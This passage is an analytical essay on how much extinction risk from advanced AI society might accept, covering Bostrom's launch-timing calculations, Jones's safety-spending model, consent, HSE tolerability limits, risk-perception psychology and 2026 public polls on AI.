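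The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With the 3% yearly discount that Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the cutoff falls to about 44%. That is still far above any risk a safety regulator has ever accepted, but the drop shows how much the result depends on people living for centuries, which nobody has yet done.

A launch can also be delayed, so Bostrom calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Without discounting, the best policy is to launch at once if the risk starts at 5%, wait eight months if it starts at 20%, and wait more than nine years if it starts at 50%. About 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, while a year of research removes only about half a percentage point from a 5% risk, so waiting at that level of risk would lead to more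 deaths than it prevents.

More cautious assumptions lengthen some of the delays but don't make the launch safe. In one version, Bostrom discounts the future at 3%, treats life after superintelligence as twice as good, and adds some aversion to gambling with years of life. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best policy is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

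Bostrom's final advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers may learn fastest once they have a nearly finished system to study, so it could be best to develop one quickly and then pause before deploying it fully. In most of these scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. A pause at the wrong time could make things worse, for example by moving development to less scrupulous countries, using up political support needed later, or turning into a permanent ban. Bostrom stresses that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

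Some readers were still appalled, including Häggström, who calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and hopes not to die "in an AI apocalypse" before reaching 65.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI's development for granted and asks what society should pay to make it safer. Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and led the United States, in effect, to give up about 4% of its output. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. The comparison doesn't prove that spending a similar share on AI safety would be right, and Jones concedes that few people think the Covid response was optimal.

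The value of life gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of output each year. Jones counts only people alive today and weighs costs and benefits equally, whereas ALARP requires reducing a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

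The amount worth spending to reduce AI risk also depends on how effective the spending is. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about a decade. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of its output every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was small and hard to reduce.

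The 15.8% figure, from the March 2025 version of the paper, is inconsistent with the value of life Jones uses. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The formula seems to compare a decade of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which would make spending look about ten times more worthwhile than it is. If so, the simulation results are too high as well.

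The case for spending 1% of output is easier to check without the model. Over ten years, the spending would cost about $8,500 per American, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,200. A reduction that large is plausible if the risk is near the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and safety research works reasonably well, but much less plausible if the total risk is 0.1%.

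### Future generations

Counting future generations makes no difference in Jones's first model, though critics often complain that models like these ignore them. Future people would lose their lives if the gamble failed, but they would all enjoy higher consumption if it succeeded, so the potential losses and gains grow in proportion.

That result depends on the assumption that nobody gets richer once the AI is off. In the second model, where the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, future people would become rich anyway and have less to gain from AI. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, and to zero if the future counts fully.

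When AI also doubles lifespans, the same change in weighting has the opposite effect, raising the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this assumes that without AI, nobody would ever find another way to lengthen lives. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans in 200 years, AI would bring the benefit forward by only 200 years, while extinction would destroy everything after that as well. In that case, caring more about the future should make society more cautious.

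In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations to later work. In a 2003 paper, he had argued that even very long delays could be justified for the sake of future people if they reduced existential risk. In the comments on the forum version of the newer paper, one reader objected that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to stake everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Answering a different critic, Bostrom did not claim that considering only existing people was the correct view, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible view and so worth studying separately. Another reader defended the approach on the grounds that people save little for distant descendants, have fewer children than ever, and in one survey didn't regard extinction as uniquely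 bad.

The point about earlier generations also applies to later ones. Harsimony warns that a rule that seems acceptable for one decision can guarantee ruin if a society keeps using it. A society that took a 30% extinction risk at each of five turning points would have a 17% chance of surviving all five.

### Consent and unequal shares

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but nobody can ask eight billion people to agree to an AI launch, and anyone who objects can't opt out. One commenter on Bostrom's paper complained that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a "utilitarian social planner", with no place for the patient's preferences. Bostrom answered that analysing a choice doesn't determine who should make it, and that a patient also benefits from knowing the odds.

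This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anybody the right to act on the result. Supporters of a fast launch can reply that a ban also affects people without their consent. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a 5% risk for a cure, and would die because others had refused it. Either decision leaves some people facing a danger they didn't choose, but the objection about consent is stronger against the launch, because a developer would be creating a new danger for people who had done nothing to invite it, while a ban would leave people with the illnesses they already had.

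The risk worth accepting also varies from person to person. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own yearly consumption, so 10% growth would be worth a yearly risk of up to 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times their yearly consumption and should refuse any risk above 0.8%. At the 1% risk in Jones's example, only the poorer person should want the AI. Bostrom similarly expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch, and notes that giving priority to the worst off would therefore shorten the best delay.

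But the poor gain only if they receive the benefits, and in Jones's model everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. An average American whose income grew by 5% while the economy grew by 10% should accept at most a 0.8% yearly risk, about half the limit for someone whose income grew by the full 10%. Someone who gained nothing should accept no risk. The models suggest one test of fairness, whether those with the least to gain would still find the risk worth taking.

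Such a test is a rule for a single wise planner. The companies that make the decisions have no reason to apply it, so it is a poor predictor of what they will do. Jones points out that an AI developer's actions have huge effects on everyone else, and raises the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms competing in a large enough market race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

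### Benefits that can wait

Jones's first model compares growth from a dangerous AI with no growth at all, which makes the AI look too attractive. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model so that the economy grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With nearly log utility and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal period for running the AI fell from 37 years to 15, and the total extinction risk fell from about 31% to 14%. In another case, the optimal choice became not to use the AI at all.

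Waiting could also make AI safer. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until further research can't reduce the risk, and only then apply the model. Houlden tested a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming 30% growth from AI. The pause was worthwhile only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the other cases, the loss from delaying growth outweighed the added safety. This is a demanding test for a pause, because any delay sacrifices a lot when growth is that fast.

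The benefits might also come from narrower AI. A system that designs medicines doesn't need to be able to run companies or write its own successors. Bostrom acknowledges that if such systems, or ordinary medical research, produced effective treatments for ageing, the best launch date for superintelligence could be considerably later. People could then wait decades for the risk to fall, because most of them would still be alive.

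I think the most damaging objection to accepting a large risk now is that safer AI might deliver most of the medical gains. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and 10% growth, longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29%. If safer AI could provide most of this benefit, we should count only what the dangerous system adds, and the acceptable risk would fall back towards 5%. The objection fails only if the cures require the most dangerous systems, and anyone who wants to run a large risk for the cures should have to show that this is so.

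### Trading with and without an upper limit

The economic approach and the tolerability framework would both generally allow an AI whose risk is below HSE's individual limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, an AI at that limit would pass Jones's test for about 50 years, with a total extinction risk of 0.5%. Their results differ for larger risks. Even if AI doesn't lengthen lives, Jones's rule allows society to start using an AI with a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7%, or 170 times the individual limit. HSE's societal limit is far stricter and would rule out nearly everything that Jones's rule allows.

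Refusing to weigh benefits against risks above a limit can lead to many deaths. A one-time 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur from all causes in 16 months. If AI succeeded and halved the world's death rate, the lives saved would make up for those expected deaths in under three years. A regulator who applied the individual risk limit would still refuse to allow the risk. But HSE suggested that people might accept even a disaster that was certain to happen if it spared them a greater misfortune, and a supporter of Bostrom's argument could say that ageing is such a misfortune.

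The best argument for keeping the upper limit on risk is that the results of trading risk against benefits depend so heavily on the assumptions. The acceptable extinction risk ranges from zero to 97%, and nobody can check most of those assumptions beforehand. A developer could honestly choose values that justified its plans. An upper limit still requires an estimate of the risk, but it doesn't require guessing how long people will live after superintelligence or how much being 55 times richer will improve their lives.

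A limit can also be much looser than HSE's. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a cap on the monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI, with a maximum delay of a year so that a rival can't overtake. Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers separately, without converting one into the other. The starting assumptions come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which continuing development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe. In one scenario, a lab spends a year entirely on safety research and then resumes its original development schedule a year late. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

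That result assumes a cap of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. The AI Futures Project's example is 1% a month, or about 11% a year for a single company. If losing control meant that everyone died, that annual risk would be more than 1,000 times HSE's individual limit. Even so, Gan finds that no policy can guarantee both the cap and the one-year maximum delay if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. The regulator would then have to allow more risk or a longer delay.

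## How feelings shape judgments of risk and benefit

The $10 million value of life in Jones's models rests largely on the extra pay that American workers get for dangerous jobs. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the same kind of evidence to study how much risk from technology the public accepts in return for its benefits. Psychologists later asked people directly and found that people often don't judge risk and benefit separately, which complicates any framework in which society weighs one against the other.

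### What people do and what they say

Starr made two assumptions, which Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote from the original paper. One was that national accident records reveal consistent patterns in the deaths that come with public use of a technology. The other was that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict what people will accept in future. From wages, accident rates and estimates of what various activities were worth, Starr drew three tentative conclusions:

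- The public accepts risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than risks it doesn't choose.
- The acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.
- People seem to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for judging other risks.

Otway and Cohen reran the calculations with Starr's data and could not reproduce his law that acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit. The law rested partly on miners' pay, which rose with the accident rate. When they subtracted the $2 an hour a miner would have earned for the same work without the danger, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to risk. For voluntary activities as a whole, the best fit had risk rising with benefit to the power of 1.8. The curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them,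 natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. Without that point, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit, which would mean accepting 64 times the risk for twice the benefit.

The benefits were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another equally reasonable method. They concluded that the results depended too much on the assumptions, though they noted that Starr had included proper warnings that later writers often left out.

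Accident records show actual risks, but people act on the risks they perceive. A miner may not know the accident rate, or may have no other job to go to, so working in a mine doesn't necessarily mean accepting its risks. The same doubt applies to HSE's limit for workers, which HSE based on the risks that large groups of workers already ran.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people instead. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they gave 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies that included food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study almost unchanged with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

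In both versions, one group scored each item's benefit to society while ignoring its risks, and another scored its risk of death while ignoring its benefits. Each person gave the lowest item 10 points and scored the rest in proportion. Everyone then decided whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer or riskier it should be. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gave the level of risk people would accept. Finally, everyone rated nine qualities of each risk, such as whether people choose to run it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

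The League members thought that half the risks should be lower, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that existing risks show what people find acceptable. The level of risk people would accept rose only modestly with the benefit, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups (on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no relation). The nine qualities mostly reduced to two. One, which Fischhoff and colleagues called dread, was highest for risks that seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. The other, unfamiliarity, was highest for risks that were new, delayed, involuntary or poorly understood.

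Thirty-five years later, Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two dimensions and nearly the same ranking of the 30 items. Their participants were more content and called only about a quarter of the risks too high. The table shows some of their averages. The last column comes from the group that had scored risk.

| Activity or technology | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk | How many times safer it should be |
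| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electric power | 86 | 33 | 1.1 |
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Motor vehicles | 60 | 50 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 | 2.5 |
| Handguns | 26 | 77 | 1.1 |
| Skiing | 21 | 29 | 12.1 |

Nuclear power scored highest of the 30 items for dread and second to handguns for risk, although cars kill far more people. But people wanted cars to become safer by a much larger factor, so dread didn't simply translate into a demand for more safety. The last column is also hard to believe, because few people can really want skiing to be 12 times safer while being satisfied with the risk from handguns. Only 33 people gave these answers, and the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared, so this kind of survey is a weak basis for setting a limit.

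Catastrophic risk from frontier AI has most of the qualities that make up both of Fischhoff's dimensions. It is new and poorly understood, it could kill enormous numbers of people at once, and most people exposed to it have no say in it.

### Opposite in the mind, together in the world

Dangerous things are often useful. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking* that the benefits people most want are "sprinkled with the seeds of disaster". Fertile land often lies on floodplains, and powerful drugs have side effects. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) add in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that society tends to ban anything dangerous and useless. The remaining activities may be useful and safe, useful and dangerous, or useless and safe, so riskier activities should be more beneficial on average.

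People often see less benefit in activities they consider riskier. Fischhoff's 1978 study, which researchers usually cite as the first evidence of this, found little relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, and so did Fox-Glassman and Weber. Later studies found a strong inverse relation. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked 575 young Swedes about 64 activities and found a correlation of −0.85 between the activities' average risk and benefit ratings. Frank (2022), in *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link*, found correlations of −0.63 and −0.69 with a shorter list, partly taken from the 1978 study.

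One explanation for the difference is that tests on 30 items or fewer can easily miss a relation of ordinary strength, as the researchers planning Frank's replication argued in Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Reply to decision letter reviews*. The choice of items also matters. The Swedish list included taking ecstasy, having an affair, reading a book and playing chess. Taking ecstasy probably is both riskier and less beneficial than reading a book, so an inverse relation across such a list is to be expected and wouldn't show that anybody had made a mistake.

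Comparing people's views of a single item is more revealing. In Frank's study, about 350 people rated both the risk and the benefit of each item. Those who thought Covid-19 vaccines were riskier also tended to think them less beneficial (a correlation of −0.62), and the same was true of handguns (−0.46). *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) also reports a very strong inverse relation in individual data from 382 people, who rated 24 activities, including some newer concerns such as fake news. But in *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues*, a 1984 study of 15 health topics, the direction of the relation depended on the topic.

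In 1994, Ali Alhakami and the psychologist Paul Slovic found that the inverse relation was linked to how good or bad people felt about an activity overall, and they proposed this feeling as the cause. People who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse. Slovic and others later called this the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits from their overall feeling about it.

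### Testing the shortcut

A correlation can't show that feelings come before judgments of risk and benefit, so Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. For 28 of them, a clock on the computer screen counted down 5.2 seconds, and then the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit. If people rely on a general feeling when they have no time to think, the inverse relation between judged risk and benefit should be stronger under time pressure.

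For each of 23 items, Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. The correlations averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and were more negative under time pressure for 19 items. The change was largest for alcoholic drinks, from 0.07 to −0.71. For nuclear power, the correlation went from −0.07 to −0.30.

With fewer than 30 students in each group, the figures for single items are very imprecise. Finucane and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each student's own risk and benefit ratings, leaving out two extreme cases, cigarettes and solar power. It averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even in a one-sided test. The time pressure was also mild. Students without a clock spent about 5.5 seconds on each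 risk rating, only roughly a second longer than those with one.

The second experiment tested the causal claim more directly. The paper reports 213 participants, all students at the University of Oregon, though its four groups add up to 219. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. One group read that all three technologies had high risk, another that they had low risk, a third that they had high benefit and the fourth that they had low benefit. No text mentioned both risk and benefit.

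The low-risk text on nuclear power described a good safety record, government inspectors at every plant, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which it said had harmed nobody's health. After students read it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned any benefits. In 10 of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the rating that the text didn't address moved in the predicted direction. The exceptions were the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives.

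Individual answers were much less consistent than the averages. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. In a third of trials it did not change, and in a sixth it moved the wrong way. When a text worked, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because they include only the students who responded as intended, who may differ from the rest. Over all trials, the other rating moved as predicted in 34% and the opposite way in 22%, which is evidence of a real tendency, though most trials did not show it.

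*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people, half of them American and half British. It used the same texts and a statistical method that allowed for each person having rated three technologies. This table shows the change, in points on the ten-point scale, in the rating that the text didn't address.

| What people read | Rating the text didn't address | Predicted change | Average change |
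| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held up well, and with a sample this large, those results are unlikely to be due to chance. The fourth prediction failed, because people who read that a technology had little benefit came to see it as less beneficial but not as riskier. There were signs of this in the original results, where both exceptions were low-benefit texts.

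### What else could explain it

The experiments show that information about risk can change judgments of benefit and, in most cases, that information about benefit can change judgments of risk. But as Efendic and colleagues point out, neither their experiments nor those of Finucane's team showed that this happens because the information changes people's feelings.

People might instead be rating net benefit. Someone asked how beneficial nuclear power is to society may sensibly subtract the harm from accidents and waste before answering. If so, a text about low risk raises the benefit rating because there is less harm to subtract. Efendic and colleagues raise a related possibility, that people take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good, and so give much the same answer to both questions.

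Skagerlund and colleagues tested whether the inverse relation arises because people rate risk and benefit side by side. When one group rated only risk and another only benefit, the correlation was −0.86, almost the same as among people who rated both. This rules out direct comparison between the two questionnaires as the cause, but someone asked only about risk or only about benefit can still answer with a net verdict that weighs both. In a second study, the inverse relation was weaker among people who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the ability to notice and override a wrong first answer. If people were carefully subtracting risk from benefit, those who were hurried or unreflective should do it less often, so this result and the time-pressure result together suggest a shortcut instead.

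The failed prediction is a problem for both the net-verdict account and the affect heuristic. Both imply that a technology should seem riskier when people hear it is nearly useless. In the first, people subtract benefit from risk. In the second, they judge risk by their general feeling about the technology, which the news should worsen. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news about risk may stir more feeling than news about missing benefits. They also suggest that people may know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous, since society wouldn't tolerate a technology that was both.

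That second suggestion adds a third kind of explanation, that people reasonably infer one quality from the other. Someone who reads that the government keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant might conclude that it considers the plants worth the trouble. Trust could also link the two judgments, because people who trust the nuclear industry will believe what it says about both safety and usefulness, while those who distrust it will doubt both. Either group could be wrong about the industry without having reasoned badly.

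Feelings probably play some part in these judgments, since they are the simplest explanation for the effects of time pressure and reflection. But the evidence doesn't justify dismissing people's views as products of the affect heuristic just because they think a technology is both dangerous and useless.

For AI, inference could produce the opposite pattern. People who expect AI to become extremely capable have reason to rate both its risks and its benefits high, and people who expect its progress to stall have reason to rate both low. Bostrom's calculations combine high risk with high benefit, because they concern a technology that could cure ageing and could also kill everyone. Anyone who judged AI from a single good or bad feeling would struggle to keep both possibilities in mind.

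Whatever the cause, a regulator can't treat the public's ratings of risk and benefit as independent evidence. A company that advertises only what its AI can do may also make the AI seem safer, even if it has done nothing about safety. Going by the replication, a critic who persuades people that AI is useless shouldn't expect them to fear it more. None of these experiments used texts about AI, so both points are extrapolations.

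If people rate a technology 7 for benefit and 5 for risk, the difference does not show that the technology is worth having, because the two ratings may not be comparable. Fox-Glassman and Chambers (2022) note in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits* that people may count risks in lives and benefits in money, or think of risks to those exposed and benefits to everyone.

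### Small probabilities and large death tolls

The tolerability framework depends on differences in probability that people have trouble feeling. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, reviews evidence of this, including an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10. They knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

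Professionals make similar errors. In another study, experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a mental patient. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused. Both wordings describe the same risk, but the first made them picture violent people and the second a single person who would probably harm nobody.

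People pay least attention to probability when an outcome is frightening or thrilling. Slovic and colleagues cite an experiment in which the appeal of an emotionally powerful gamble barely changed when its probability went from 99% to 1%. In another study they cite, toxicologists distinguished between high and low exposures to a chemical that causes cancer, but members of the public tended to think any exposure was quite risky. Once people can vividly imagine an outcome, they seem to respond more to its possibility than to its probability. This would explain why telling people that a nuclear accident is very unlikely often fails to reassure them.

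Human extinction is so frightening that a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 may feel much like 1 in a million. For eight billion people, the first means eight million expected deaths a year and the second means 8,000. The first is ten times HSE's limit for individual risk to the public, and the second is the boundary of its broadly acceptable region. Someone who can't feel the difference would give little credit to a safety programme that cut AI risk from the first level to the second.

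People also respond weakly to the number of deaths. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. If the disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. If it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000. People seemed to judge the grant by the share of lives saved, so they required the institute to save many more lives when the disease threatened more people.

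Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million looks trivial when people judge it by the share of lives saved, because the expected saving is only a millionth of the world's population. In the ALARP formula, the same cut averts an expected 8,000 deaths and is worth £18 billion. A disaster that killed eight billion people would kill 8,000 times as many as one that killed a million, but nobody can feel 8,000 times as much dread. Feelings can therefore make people too relaxed about the largest disasters as well as too afraid of remote ones.

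### Whether regulators should correct the public

Many economists and lawyers conclude that regulators should resist public fear. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk within reason*, argue that society worries too much about unlikely but vivid dangers, and too little about familiar ones such as cars and diet. They say people also give too much weight to hard-to-estimate risks from frontier technologies, and to harms caused by acting rather than by failing to act. Both tendencies bear directly on AI, and the second would lead people to mind a death caused by AI more than a death from a disease that a delayed AI might have cured.

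Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, gave the best-known version of this view. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that people feeling strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. He concluded that a government that simply responds to their demands will spend heavily on tiny risks and neglect larger ones. Sunstein wanted agencies to inform the public and to rely on experts and cost-benefit analysis. But he accepted that fear is itself a harm, so reducing it can be worth some money even when the danger is small. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that governments should respect people's values but not their factual mistakes.

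Slovic and colleagues draw a different lesson from much of the same evidence. They admit that feelings sometimes mislead people and that advertisers exploit this, but they argue that nobody can reason well about risk without feelings. They cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio's account of people who make worse decisions because certain kinds of brain damage have left them without the good and bad feelings that normally attach to imagined outcomes. Dread is also linked to features of a risk that death counts leave out, such as whether the people in danger chose the risk, can control it, and share in the benefits.

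Slovic has also long argued that experts' risk estimates reflect value judgments. His standard example is American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, which became safer measured by accidental deaths per million tons of coal but more dangerous measured by accidental deaths per thousand miners. Neither measure is wrong, but a mine owner would have reason to prefer the first and a miner's family the second.

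The two sides argued directly in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that what Sunstein treated as mistakes were often disagreements about how society should be run. If so, handing decisions to insulated experts would silence one side of a political argument. Sunstein replied that many fears come from ordinary factual errors and have little to do with views about society. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) questioned whether officials overreact to vivid, unlikely dangers, while granting that most people who die early do not die in disasters.

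Sunstein has the better case on arithmetic. Preferring 7 beans in 100 to 1 in 10 doesn't express a value, and neither does discharging a patient because a report used a percentage. A regulator who copied such reactions would protect the public less well by the public's own standards. Slovic has the better case on consent and fairness. Someone who objects that AI developers are risking other people's lives for their own profit hasn't miscalculated anything, and a more accurate probability wouldn't answer the objection. HSE's framework accommodates both arguments, since its assessors estimate the risk by technical methods and consider dread, unfairness and distrust separately as societal concerns.

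For frontier AI, experts cannot yet do the technical part of that division of labour. Correcting a public error requires a better figure. Experts on nuclear power could offer one, even if many people distrusted it. Experts on AI disagree about the chance of extinction by a factor of thousands, and Field's survey suggests that they disagree first about what kind of thing AI is. They may also be relying on feelings. The forensic clinicians were experienced professionals judging a familiar kind of case, yet changing the wording of one sentence doubled their refusals. A regulator can tell people that a 1 in 1,000,000 risk is a thousand times smaller than a 1 in 1,000 risk, but nobody can yet tell them with authority which of the two they face.

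## What the public thinks of AI's risks and benefits

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

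Other pollsters get similar results from different questions. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026, leaving out any that let people sign themselves up. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. The size of the gap depended on the wording, especially on whether there was a middle option. The Pew Research Center offered one, and 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.

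Opinion has also become more negative. In 2021, when Pew first asked its question, with slightly different wording, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. The ratio is now more than five to one. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group, estimated that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI and 31% expected more harm than good, roughly the reverse of Quinnipiac's result. Rethink Priorities and Quinnipiac used different methods, which may explain part of the change.

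### Likelihood, feeling and acceptance

A regulator using HSE's framework would want to know how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, how they feel about AI, and how much risk they would accept for which benefits. Polls mostly measure how people feel, and readers can easily mistake the results for answers to the other two questions.

In another Quinnipiac poll, in September, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. That may be true, but people's level of concern is a poor measure of how large they think the risk is. One person can be very concerned about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, while another is only somewhat concerned about a 1 in 10 chance because they feel they can't do anything about it.

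People can seem less worried about AI when they are asked which causes of extinction are most likely. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 for the single most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. To track public awareness of the danger from AI, the Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list the three events most likely to cause extinction within 100 years, and counts those who include AI as aware. Both questions measure only how people rank the threats, and someone who ranks AI below nuclear war may still think its risk is high.

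Researchers have asked experts more exact questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, assuming AI advanced rapidly by 2030. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Pollsters could ask the public about the same death toll and deadline.

Poll respondents can say AI is developing too fast without giving anything up, so their answers are weak evidence of what risk they would accept. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 people in the same poll said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. These answers give a rough order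 of priorities, but respondents could call every goal very important, so the poll doesn't show how much innovation they would give up for more control.

### How people combine risk and benefit

People can worry about AI and still expect large benefits from it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports both attitudes, and researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that American adults saw both risks and benefits. To learn how people weigh the risks against the benefits, researchers need each person to rate both.

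*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,100 Germans chosen to represent the population. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as improving our health, determining warfare or being humorous. Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

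The average rating was +35 for risk, −5 for usefulness and −20 for overall value. People saw the most risk in criminals misusing AI (+68) and the most benefit in AI making medical diagnoses (+32). Statements with higher risk ratings tended to have lower benefit ratings, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 statements. People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64.

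The correlation across statements partly reflects which statements were on the list. "AI is misused by criminals" describes a harm, so hardly anyone would call it useful. The correlation across individuals is better evidence of the affect heuristic. But Brauner and colleagues only measured opinions and didn't try to change how people felt about AI, so they can't show that feelings caused the pattern.

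Respondents also hardly distinguished between risk to themselves and harm to society. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.93, and the researchers dropped the rating of harm to society. HSE assesses individual risk and societal concerns separately, but a regulator couldn't use answers like these to measure each one.

Risk ratings also had no clear relation to likelihood. Respondents seem to have rated mainly how bad each development would be if it happened. That is a sensible way to read the question, but it means a regulator can't learn anything about probability from the ratings.

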